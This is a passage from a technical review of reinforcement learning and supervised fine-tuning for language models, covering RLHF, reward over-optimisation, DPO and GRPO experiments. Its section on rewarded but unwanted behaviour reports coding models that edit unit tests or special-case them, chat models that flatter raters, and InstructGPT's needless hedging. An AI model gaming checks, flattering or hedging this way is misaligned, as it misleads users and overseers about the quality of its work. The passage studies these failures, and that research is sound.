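Real experiments have looked more like the last case. Song and colleagues repeated the procedure on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It lasted no longer in larger models than in small ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model solved more questions on the first try but fewer when given many tries. Song and colleagues suggest that the model failed to identify rare correct answers and converged on common wrong ones.

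These models judged their own answers, so the procedure added no outside information, whereas a unit test or a Lean check adds some each time it runs. An outside check also stays accurate as the model improves, but a learned judge may not. When Song and colleagues used one model to judge another, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers, because a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

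The model can therefore keep improving only if some of its sampled answers are still better than its current average and the verifier can still identify them. It also needs prompts that it does not yet answer perfectly, because a prompt gives no gradient when all of its sampled answers get the same reward.

### Go and chess as precedents

DeepMind's game-playing programs are the best-known example of systems surpassing their demonstrators. AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves of human Go experts, then improved by playing against itself. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, it was stronger than every earlier version. AlphaZero applied a similar method to chess, shogi and Go, also without human games.

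All four premises hold in these games. The program can try different moves, and searching ahead finds some that are better than its first choice. The rules determine who has won, so the verifier is always correct. Training then makes the successful moves more probable. Self-play also keeps the difficulty appropriate, because the opponent improves at the same rate as the player.

Text generation has far more options than a board game. Chess has 20 legal first moves and Go has 361, few enough for a program to consider each one. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of just 100 tokens.

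Go and language differ in how often an untrained model is rewarded, as well as in the number of options. The number of possible Go games is also astronomical, but when two copies of an untrained program play each other, one of them wins, however badly both play. Random tokens almost never form a correct proof, so a verifier would reject nearly every answer from an untrained language model, leaving RL with almost nothing to reinforce. RL on language models therefore starts from a pre-trained model, which already gives most of its probability to plausible text. AlphaZero's success shows that RL with an exact verifier can replace demonstrations in a game, but it is weak evidence that RL can take a language model far from what pre-training made plausible.

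### Unsolved Erdős problems

Unsolved mathematics problems directly test whether a language model can produce an answer that nobody has demonstrated. Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In 2026, Bloom chose 68 that were still open in August and that he considered especially interesting and difficult. The research organisation Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark. A model has one attempt per problem, with a limit of 300 dollars and 72 hours, and must submit a proof or disproof that passes Lean's checks.

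Adamczewski and Bloom report that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. In additional attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved three more.

One of the five problems dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra's disproof shows that, for any fraction, the largest number can be smaller than that fraction of 2ⁿ.

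Astra's repeated attempts illustrate the first premise. It solved two of the problems in every attempt, one in two of four attempts, and the other two in only one of three. Its six disproofs of one problem seem to contain three distinct arguments. But 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solution.

Other results suggest that simple sampling and checking accounts for much of this success. In an earlier project, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 Erdős statements, some of which were variants or parts of a problem. According to a Russian news report, *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), when the researchers returned to those nine, a simpler agent that alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean also solved them all, though it cost more on the hardest ones.

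The number of solutions has grown quickly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counts 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, including solutions from outside Epoch AI. Many came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic announced a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and independent mathematicians confirmed that it passed several proof checkers. This is a less clear case of an answer without a human precedent because, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, another mathematician had written a long draft proof without AI and shared his work with colleagues months earlier.

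A model can also appear to solve a problem by finding a forgotten solution. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom did not know about. Forgotten solutions are less likely to explain the benchmark results, because mathematicians have studied most of the 68 problems closely. Among the models Epoch AI had evaluated by the end of October, all those with a published cutoff date had training data that ended before the first known solution appeared.

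A new proof may still consist of known techniques arranged in a new way. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to an existing method can solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to judge how new the ideas are.

The results support the second premise in its strong form, since Astra wrote correct answers that no human was known to have written. They also support the third, because Lean identified those answers. They provide little evidence about the fourth, because Lean did its checking after training had ended, while the model worked on each problem. They also don't show whether Astra's ability came from pre-training or from RL. Separating the two would require giving Astra's base model the same tools and budget, and Epoch AI tested only finished models. Even that comparison could mislead, because a base model might fail simply by not following the instructions or not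 submitting its proof in the required form.

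## Evidence from training on human preferences

Unlike in the Erdős experiments, researchers working with human preferences used rankings to change the model's weights. Their verifier, a reward model, was much less reliable than Lean.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They began with SFT on short summaries that posters had written of their own posts. Contractors then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers fitted a reward model to the contractors' choices and ran PPO on the SFT model, using the reward model's score and a KL penalty.

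Contractors chose between each model's summary and the one written by the poster. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. A model that imitated the posters perfectly would score 50%, so RLHF had surpassed both the SFT models and the typical demonstration.

The RLHF models also wrote longer summaries, which contractors tended to prefer. To control for length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the contractors' choices from the models being compared and the ratio of their summaries' lengths, then used it to estimate preferences at equal length. Length explained about a third of the gap between RLHF and SFT at 6.7 billion parameters. At equal length, contractors still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

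This lead is modest. If a poster wrote two summaries and a perfect judge picked the better one, it would have about the same lead over another summary by that poster. The contractors often disagreed with one another, which pulls any preference rate towards 50%, so the model's real advantage was probably somewhat larger. But the model was compared with one casual attempt, so the result is little evidence of how it would fare against the best summary a person could write.

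Other checks suggest the summaries improved in substance. Contractors rated the RLHF models higher than the SFT models for accuracy, coherence and especially coverage of the important points. They gave the larger RLHF model's summaries the top overall score 45% of the time, about twice as often as the summaries written by the posters themselves. The larger RLHF model also copied slightly less of the post's wording than the SFT model.

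The improvement carried over to news articles, which neither Reddit model had trained on. On a seven-point scale, the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model scored 4.41 and the RLHF model 5.25, close to the 5.40 of a model fine-tuned on news summaries. The RLHF model's summaries were on average 48 characters longer than the SFT model's. The researchers estimated that 100 more characters raised the score by 0.38 points for the SFT model and 0.87 for the RLHF model. Length would therefore account for roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points of the 0.84-point difference.

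The news data also show that demonstrations can be easy to beat. Copying the first three sentences of each article scored 6.23, while the human-written reference summaries scored 5.54. The references came from highlights on news sites, which often left out facts readers would know from the headline. Copying still scored slightly higher after an adjustment for length.

Stiennon and colleagues found that RLHF beat SFT when the SFT model was trained on summaries written by Reddit users. They could not afford to spend as many hours collecting excellent demonstrations as they had spent on comparisons, so their experiment leaves open whether SFT on better demonstrations would have done as well for the same money.

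### InstructGPT

OpenAI's 2022 paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* applied the method to requests from OpenAI's customers, such as writing, brainstorming and answering questions. The researchers trained SFT and RLHF versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They called the RLHF model InstructGPT. In direct comparisons, contractors preferred its answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter SFT model 73.4% of the time.

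In the paper's best-known result, contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is weaker evidence about RL, because GPT-3 had only been pre-trained, while the smaller model had also had both SFT and RLHF. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences, which suggests that the model had not merely learned the tastes of those who had supplied it.

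A preference rate reflects length and tone as well as substance, but the contractors also recorded specific faults. When a task required the model to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This is a gain in substance, although the comparison again includes the effect of SFT.

The main preference tests compared each model with the SFT model, so they do not show whether InstructGPT wrote better answers than the contractors' demonstrations. RLHF also used more data than SFT, since it added the contractors' rankings to their demonstrations. At the largest model size, it took about twelve times as much computation as SFT, but less than 2% of the computation used for pre-training.

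RLHF made the model worse at some other tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing pre-training text into the RL updates, which had little effect on how often contractors preferred the model's answers. Increasing the KL penalty instead greatly reduced the reward and never fully restored the reading comprehension scores.

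### When annotators write no better than the model

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models, gives a practical reason to switch from demonstrations to preference comparisons. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 demonstrations. The researchers had checked 180 human-written answers against samples from their SFT model and found that the samples were often competitive. They then put more annotation effort into preference comparisons, eventually collecting over 1.4 million.

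The argument for this switch is that people can often rank answers better than they can write them. Someone who cannot write a good sonnet may still know which of two is better. If the model already writes about as well as the annotators, it learns little from more of their demonstrations, but reliable comparisons still show which of its own answers to reinforce. Meta's check supports the claim about writing, though only on 180 examples. The claim about ranking depends on how reliable the annotators and the reward model are.

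Meta's early rounds of RLHF used rejection-sampling fine-tuning rather than a policy-gradient method such as PPO. The 70-billion-parameter model generated several answers to each prompt, and the reward model selected the best one. Meta then fine-tuned the model on the selected answers. Meta also trained the smaller models on these answers, which is a form of distillation.

Repeating this process improved the model overall, but the third version, which trained only on samples from the second, became worse at writing rhyming poetry. In later rounds, the researchers added the best samples from all earlier versions and reported that this largely solved the problem.

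### A later comparison on instruction following

In these early experiments, RLHF had the advantage of human comparisons, which SFT never received. In *RLSR*, Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025) removed that advantage by running SFT and RL on the same 100,000 prompts and demonstrations. For RL, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. A separate network turned each answer and the demonstration into vectors that represent their meaning, and the reward was the similarity between the two vectors.

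On AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges answers in place of people, Qwen2.5-7B achieved a win rate of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RL alone, and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL.

The demonstration would receive the highest possible reward, so this method cannot reward an answer for being better than the demonstration, and RL's gain must have come from something else. A plausible explanation is that two phrasings with the same meaning receive almost the same reward, whereas SFT pushes the model towards the demonstrator's exact words. RL also used more computation, which could explain some of the gain, and a win rate cannot separate better content from a style that the judge favours.

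Results on other tests were mixed. With a different set of demonstrations, SFT raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the coding test HumanEval from 56.7% to 65.2%. RL left the score at 56.7% or raised it to 62.8%, depending on which network measured similarity. On competition mathematics, SFT lowered the score from 25.0% to 20.0%, while RL barely changed it.

### How well the reward model can judge

Ranking helps only if the verifier can tell which answers are better. For Llama 2, annotators chose the answer they preferred and recorded how strongly they preferred it. The table shows how often Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with their choices on new helpfulness comparisons. Random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

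| Annotator's judgement of the chosen answer | Reward model agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |
| All comparisons | 63.2% |

The reward model is therefore most useful when answers differ a lot in quality. Even a weak signal can improve a policy if its errors are random and training averages it over many thousands of samples. Averaging does not remove an error that always favours the same kind of answer.

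Judging samples can also become harder after RL. In the Reddit experiment, two contractors comparing samples from the 6.7-billion-parameter SFT model agreed with each other 71% of the time, and the reward model agreed with a contractor 70% of the time. On samples from the RLHF model, agreement fell to about 60% between contractors and about 62% between the reward model and a contractor. The figure for agreement between contractors is uncertain by about six points, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that a better model's mistakes are harder to spot.

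The Reddit reward model was also consistently biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score less than two-thirds of the time. A policy that maximises such a score will learn to write longer summaries whether or not readers want them.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

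Reward over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true quality of the answers. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when contractors judged their model's summaries. Optimising lightly against an early reward model improved the summaries, but with stronger optimisation the contractors preferred them less, and eventually the score was negatively correlated with human preferences.

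Measuring the whole curve with human judges would be expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced them with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the true quality of the answers. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

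Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in the gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods. Roughly, α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation then lowers it. The RL formula does not hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

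Setting the derivatives to zero gives the point where true quality starts to fall. For best-of-n, this peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For RL, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain falls to zero when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

The next table compares the gain predicted by the best-of-n formula, using illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.25, with the gain from a perfect verifier when quality is normally distributed. Gains are in standard deviations of true quality.

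| Samples (n) | Gain with a perfect verifier | Gain with the imperfect reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 4.3 | 0.66 |

The answers chosen from 60,000 samples are hardly better than those chosen from four, though the reward model scores them much higher. Gao and colleagues worked out the form of the best-of-n curve from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

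Random errors alone would not make quality fall. Suppose the reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. Quality then keeps rising with the score, but only half as fast. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from the answers on which the reward model trained. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length has stopped helping.

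Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak quality of the policy's answers. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's.

RL moved much further from the original policy in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same improvement. Some of that movement does not affect the reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare two methods' progress. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results were much closer, and RL reached a slightly higher peak in true quality. Adding a KL penalty to RL had about the same effect on true quality as stopping the training early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

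Collecting new comparisons during training should help more. If RL covers the same total distance in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the RL formula predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the stages can be summed. Meta similarly collected comparisons for Llama 2 in weekly batches, using answers from the latest models to keep the reward model accurate.

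The gold model itself only approximates human judgement. The experiment measures how the proxy's errors affect the result, but it cannot detect mistakes in the gold model or cases where people prefer an answer that only looks right.

### How many comparisons it takes

The number of comparisons also limits how much a policy can gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive this limit for answers whose true quality is normally distributed and independent, with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. Nothing is known about the rest, so each of them is of average quality as far as the policy can tell. At best, the policy picks the best relevant answer among those that people compared. If a share p of all answers is relevant to a prompt, the average gain is at most

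$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence from the original policy. The part with K is the same limit that Mroueh derived for a perfect verifier. The other part means that moving further than about ln(pM) cannot help unless there are more comparisons.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true quality that best-of-n reached on new prompts rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity grew by only about 40% as M grew 500-fold. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish strongly.

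The pattern persisted when the researchers added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and also when they reweighted sampled answers to imitate RL with a KL penalty. They did not train a policy with RL, which might find answers outside the original samples and exploit errors that best-of-n would miss.

### Rewarded but unwanted behaviour

Sampling and ranking can also produce bad behaviour that no demonstration contained, such as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers intended. Training a model to imitate demonstrations is unlikely to teach it a trick that the demonstrators never used. But in RL, if a sampled answer uses the trick and scores well, training will make the trick more common.

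The Reddit reward models had weaknesses of this kind. Stiennon and colleagues took human summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people do not usually ask for advice, and added the sentence "What should I do?" The smaller reward model scored the altered version higher about two-thirds of the time. The larger one usually scored the original higher, but in over 40% of tests it preferred a post's title written twice to the same title written once.

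InstructGPT seems to have learned to hedge unnecessarily from its contractors' preferences. When asked what would happen if a cannonball hit a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict it accurately, then listed factors such as the cannonball's size and weight. The researchers suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging even when the answer was obvious, because they had told the contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty.

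Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on human comparisons. The curve that Gao and colleagues found for RL also fitted these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

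Work from 2025 and 2026 describes reward hacking of both automatic checks and learned reward models. Coding models have passed unit tests by changing the tests or by writing code that handles only the tested cases, and chat models have learned to flatter users who rate agreeable answers highly. A base model may already produce such outputs occasionally, so reward hacking does not by itself show that RL has created a new ability.

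## What reinforcement learning adds to supervised training on the same data

There is a reason to expect RL to add nothing when it trains on the same data as a supervised method. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that a reward model cannot hold more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was fitted to. Sampling new answers from the policy also doesn't create new preferences.

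This follows from the data-processing inequality. Let X be people's preferences, D the dataset of comparisons, and R a reward model computed from D alone. Then

$$I(X;R)\le I(X;D),$$

where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The same limit applies to any new answers that R ranks.

The inequality limits the amount of information, not how easily training can use it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so self-play adds no information to them, yet AlphaZero needed self-play to become strong. The inequality also constrains RLVR less, because a unit test or answer key can supply information that the demonstrations lack.

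### When both methods should give the same policy

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It treats the policy itself as one, with the reward

$$r_\pi(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

DPO gives an answer a high reward if it is more probable under the policy than under the reference model. It puts this reward into the usual reward-model loss and adjusts the policy until the rewards match people's choices. DPO is an offline method when it trains on a fixed set of comparisons, whereas online methods generate new answers from the policy and score them.

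Swamy and colleagues prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the separate reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy. Both then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so the reward model ends up equal to the reward of the DPO policy, π̂. RL on that reward, with a KL penalty, looks for the policy q that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\beta\ln\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\hat\pi).$$

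The right-hand side is largest when q equals π̂, so RL finds the same policy as DPO. The result holds for any number of comparisons, but it assumes that both methods find the exact optimum and that the network can represent it.

### Online training still won

Swamy and colleagues tested this prediction on the Reddit summarisation data, with Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the demonstrations (SFT), then trained it with offline DPO on about 93,000 comparisons. They also trained a reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model and adding only one layer to output the score.

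For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. Both versions used DPO, so the optimiser, its settings and the number of updates stayed the same, and only the training pairs differed. The policy generated all its summaries before the updates began, so this was a single round of on-policy data rather than continuous RL.

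GPT-4o judged the summaries, and the online models' win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed roughly constant when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the comparisons. An online round also improved a policy that had already finished offline DPO, without any new human data. All main comparisons used three random seeds. Online training also did better on a measure that combined the likelihood of the human data with the KL penalty, so bias in GPT-4o's judgments does not explain the result.

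### Six explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues considered six explanations. The simplest is that feedback on the policy's own answers is more useful than feedback on other people's or models' answers. They object that this does not identify a mechanism, because a reward model trained on the old answers labels the new ones.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that offline methods fail to keep the policy close to the reference model on answers missing from the dataset. In earlier studies, adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not completely close the gap. In the Pythia experiment, both versions also used the same form of regularisation.

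Extra online samples might instead make optimisation easier, just as extra filled-in cells make a Sudoku easier to solve even when the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers added new prompts and nearly tripled the online dataset, but the win rate barely improved. This counts against the explanation, though it shows only that adding still more samples did not help.

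Reward models might also make better use of varied data. The Reddit comparisons included summaries from many models, so the researchers built a narrower dataset of samples from only the SFT policy and had GPT-4o choose the winners. An online round after offline DPO still improved the policy. But online training that started from the SFT policy now only matched offline DPO, which suggests that on-policy data does matter, because offline training closed the gap with online training once its data came from the policy itself.

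A fifth explanation is that reward models generalise better than policies to unfamiliar answers. The researchers compared a separate reward model with a policy and a DPO policy, both used as reward models. The separate model predicted held-out comparisons best and the DPO policy worst. The order was the same when each picked the best of many new samples. These results support the explanation but do not show why the separate model was already better on familiar data.

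The remaining explanation is that a good reward function is often simpler than a good policy. In a maze, for example, learning a reward only requires learning that routes which reach the exit without crossing a wall are better than all others, while learning a policy directly requires data on the best direction in every square.

A language model has a similar problem at each token. The ideal score of a partial answer depends on all the ways to finish it,

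$$Q(x,y_{\le t})=\ln\sum_{\text{completions}}\exp r(x,y),$$

while a reward model only judges the finished answer. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples, the reward model will be more accurate than the policy, even though the same network could represent either. RL then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while offline training searches among all policies.

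### Where the gap should disappear

If this explanation is right, online training should have no advantage when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In one, models wrote two-word summaries, with a limit of 5 tokens instead of 53, so choosing each token required little planning. An online round after offline DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 point.

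In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A model could compute this reward only if it had every reference, and then it could copy them. Online training did not improve the score, but another epoch of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the offline policy had not reached the maximum.

Summaries seem easy to judge. A reward model much smaller than the policy selected the best summary almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better. If the explanation is right, the advantage of online training should also vanish with unlimited data, but the experiment did not reach that point.

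Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, challenge part of this account. They prove that a policy used as a reward model can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. The policy can rate every correct answer at least δ higher than every wrong one while raising the total probability of correct answers by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 3, that factor is about 20, so a model that started with one correct answer in a billion would still almost never produce one.

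They confirmed this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but thought to be hard to find. A one-billion-parameter Pythia model trained as an implicit reward model generated no correct routes, but it recognised them in new networks 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model.

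Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on specific words. These models did worse than separate reward models on paraphrased or translated answers, but as well or better on maths and code, which were absent from their training data. The reliance on specific words could also explain the cases where online training had no advantage, since a two-word summary can hardly be paraphrased and ROUGE-L rewards exact words. The experiments support the claim that a separate reward model learns more from the same comparisons, but why it does so is less certain.

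*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) compared offline DPO with versions that refreshed the sampling policy at different intervals. On open-ended requests, online DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 56.6% higher than offline DPO's. Refreshing every 5 or 10 updates worked about as well as refreshing at every update. Online DPO slightly outperformed GRPO on tasks with automatically checkable answers, so much of the benefit seems to come from recent samples rather than from a particular RL algorithm.

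### Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a stronger baseline than ordinary SFT because, like RL, it uses the model's own answers and the same check. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares RFT with GRPO on synthetic arithmetic problems. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of whole numbers, then apply a final operation such as a count or a median. A program checks the answer.

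The base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, wrote 192 answers to each training problem. RFT trained the model on the correct ones for several epochs. GRPO drew eight answers per problem from the current policy at each of 300 steps. For each set of training problems, Chaudhry tried nine settings for RFT but only one for GRPO, so that a poorly tuned baseline could not explain any advantage for GRPO.

The table shows accuracy (%) on new problems when the model always chose its most probable token. The base model scored 67.3%.

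| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |
| 73 that the base model sometimes solved | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |

With the easy and mixed problems, both methods had 19,200 sampled answers. GRPO's answers were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. Even if every RFT answer cut off by the limit had been correct, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points.

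Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. The base model solved 29.0% of them, the RFT models between 23.3% and 29.7%, and the GRPO models between 40.7% and 58.0%. RFT had few hard examples to train on, because sampling a hard problem yields few correct answers. About a third of the mixed training problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers.

Chaudhry had predicted that RFT would recover most of GRPO's advantage if problems the base model always or never solved were removed, because GRPO learns nothing from groups with identical rewards, but this filter did not help. Three rounds of RFT, with new samples from the latest model in the second and third, did help, scoring 70.1% and closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. This gain is not much larger than the 2.3 points by which scores could change when Chaudhry evaluated the same model on another machine.

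The remaining gap could exist because GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times, used failed answers, had a higher learning rate, or drew more samples than RFT for the 73 selected problems. RFT might also have done better with a limit on the number of answers per easy problem. The experiment shows that, for one model and one kind of problem, GRPO beat fine-tuning on samples drawn once from the base model.

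### What wrong answers contribute

RL can learn from wrong answers by making them less probable, whereas RFT discards them. Let p be the probability that the current policy answers a prompt correctly. If right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get 0, the average policy gradient is ∇p, the direction that increases p fastest. Giving wrong answers −1 and right ones 0 produces the same average gradient, because −∇(1 − p) = ∇p.

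Wrong answers therefore do not change the average direction of the update for a prompt, provided the samples come from the current policy. They still matter because training uses a limited number of samples. Suppose a prompt has two correct solutions and the policy samples only one. Rewarding that solution takes probability from both the other solution and the wrong answers. Penalising a wrong answer instead frees probability that can go to both correct solutions.

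GRPO also weights prompts differently. With large groups, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the average gradient to

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

The multiplier is 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 4.6 for one that it solves 5% of the time. GRPO therefore more than doubles the weight of a hard prompt relative to a medium one, compared with training on correct answers alone. A prompt that the policy solves 95% of the time gets the same extra weight.

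Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested the effects of on-policy data and wrong answers separately in *RL's Razor*. They used four methods to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on science questions.

| Method | Source of answers | Uses wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | current policy | yes |
| 1–0 Reinforce | current policy | no |
| SimPO | fixed dataset | yes |
| SFT | fixed dataset | no |

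1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO behaved much like SFT. GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, the two on-policy methods, reached higher accuracy on the science questions while staying closer to the original model. This suggests that whether the model generated its own training answers mattered more than whether training used wrong answers.

Earlier results mostly agree, according to Chaudhry's summary. Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that training only on correct samples was competitive with GRPO when every round drew new samples. They attributed GRPO's main advantage to discarding prompts that the model always got wrong. Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that penalising wrong answers alone often matched GRPO. Reinforcing only correct answers raised pass@1 but lowered pass@k for larger k, as one would expect if this training concentrates probability on the solutions the model happens to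 sample.

### When SFT leaves little for RL to learn

RL may add almost nothing after supervised training on good demonstrations. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to diagnose failures in simulated AI training jobs. A program generated the tasks and 1,200 perfect demonstrations, and gave partial credit for each correct part of an answer. The table gives average scores out of 100. The shifted test used new wordings and variants of the same kinds of fault.

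| Model | Hard test | Shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 30.9 | 34.0 |
| GRPO only | 32.5 | 37.0 |
| SFT only | 82.8 | 85.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 83.0 | 85.8 |

The main analysis covered tasks that required calculations or involved interacting faults. On the hard test, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). Because that interval includes zero, the study did not detect an improvement. On the shifted test, GRPO added 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68).

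SFT left about 17 points to gain on the hard test, and GRPO recovered roughly 1% of them. Sagtani and Garg suggest that the remaining errors were too consistent for GRPO to learn from. If every answer in a GRPO group misses the same part, no answer has a positive advantage. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks where the SFT model lost points, its three test answers all received the same score.

The training run was also small, with one random seed, 60 steps and a low learning rate. GRPO alone raised the score on the hard test by only 1.6 points, although the untrained model had far more room to improve. The study therefore does not show whether longer RL training would have found better answers. It does show that when a model is trained with SFT and then RL, crediting RL with the whole improvement can be badly misleading.

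### Transfer to new tasks

RL may also improve generalisation, which performance on the training task doesn't measure. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues compared SFT and RL on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the tasks to test whether the models' learning transferred. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that performance on the changed tasks declined continuously during SFT. Chu and colleagues concluded that models trained with SFT tend to memorise their training data, while models trained with RL learn rules that carry over.

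Later papers dispute how general this conclusion is. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues used demonstrations without long worked reasoning. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that ordinary SFT could match or beat RL on new tasks when trained on suitable data.

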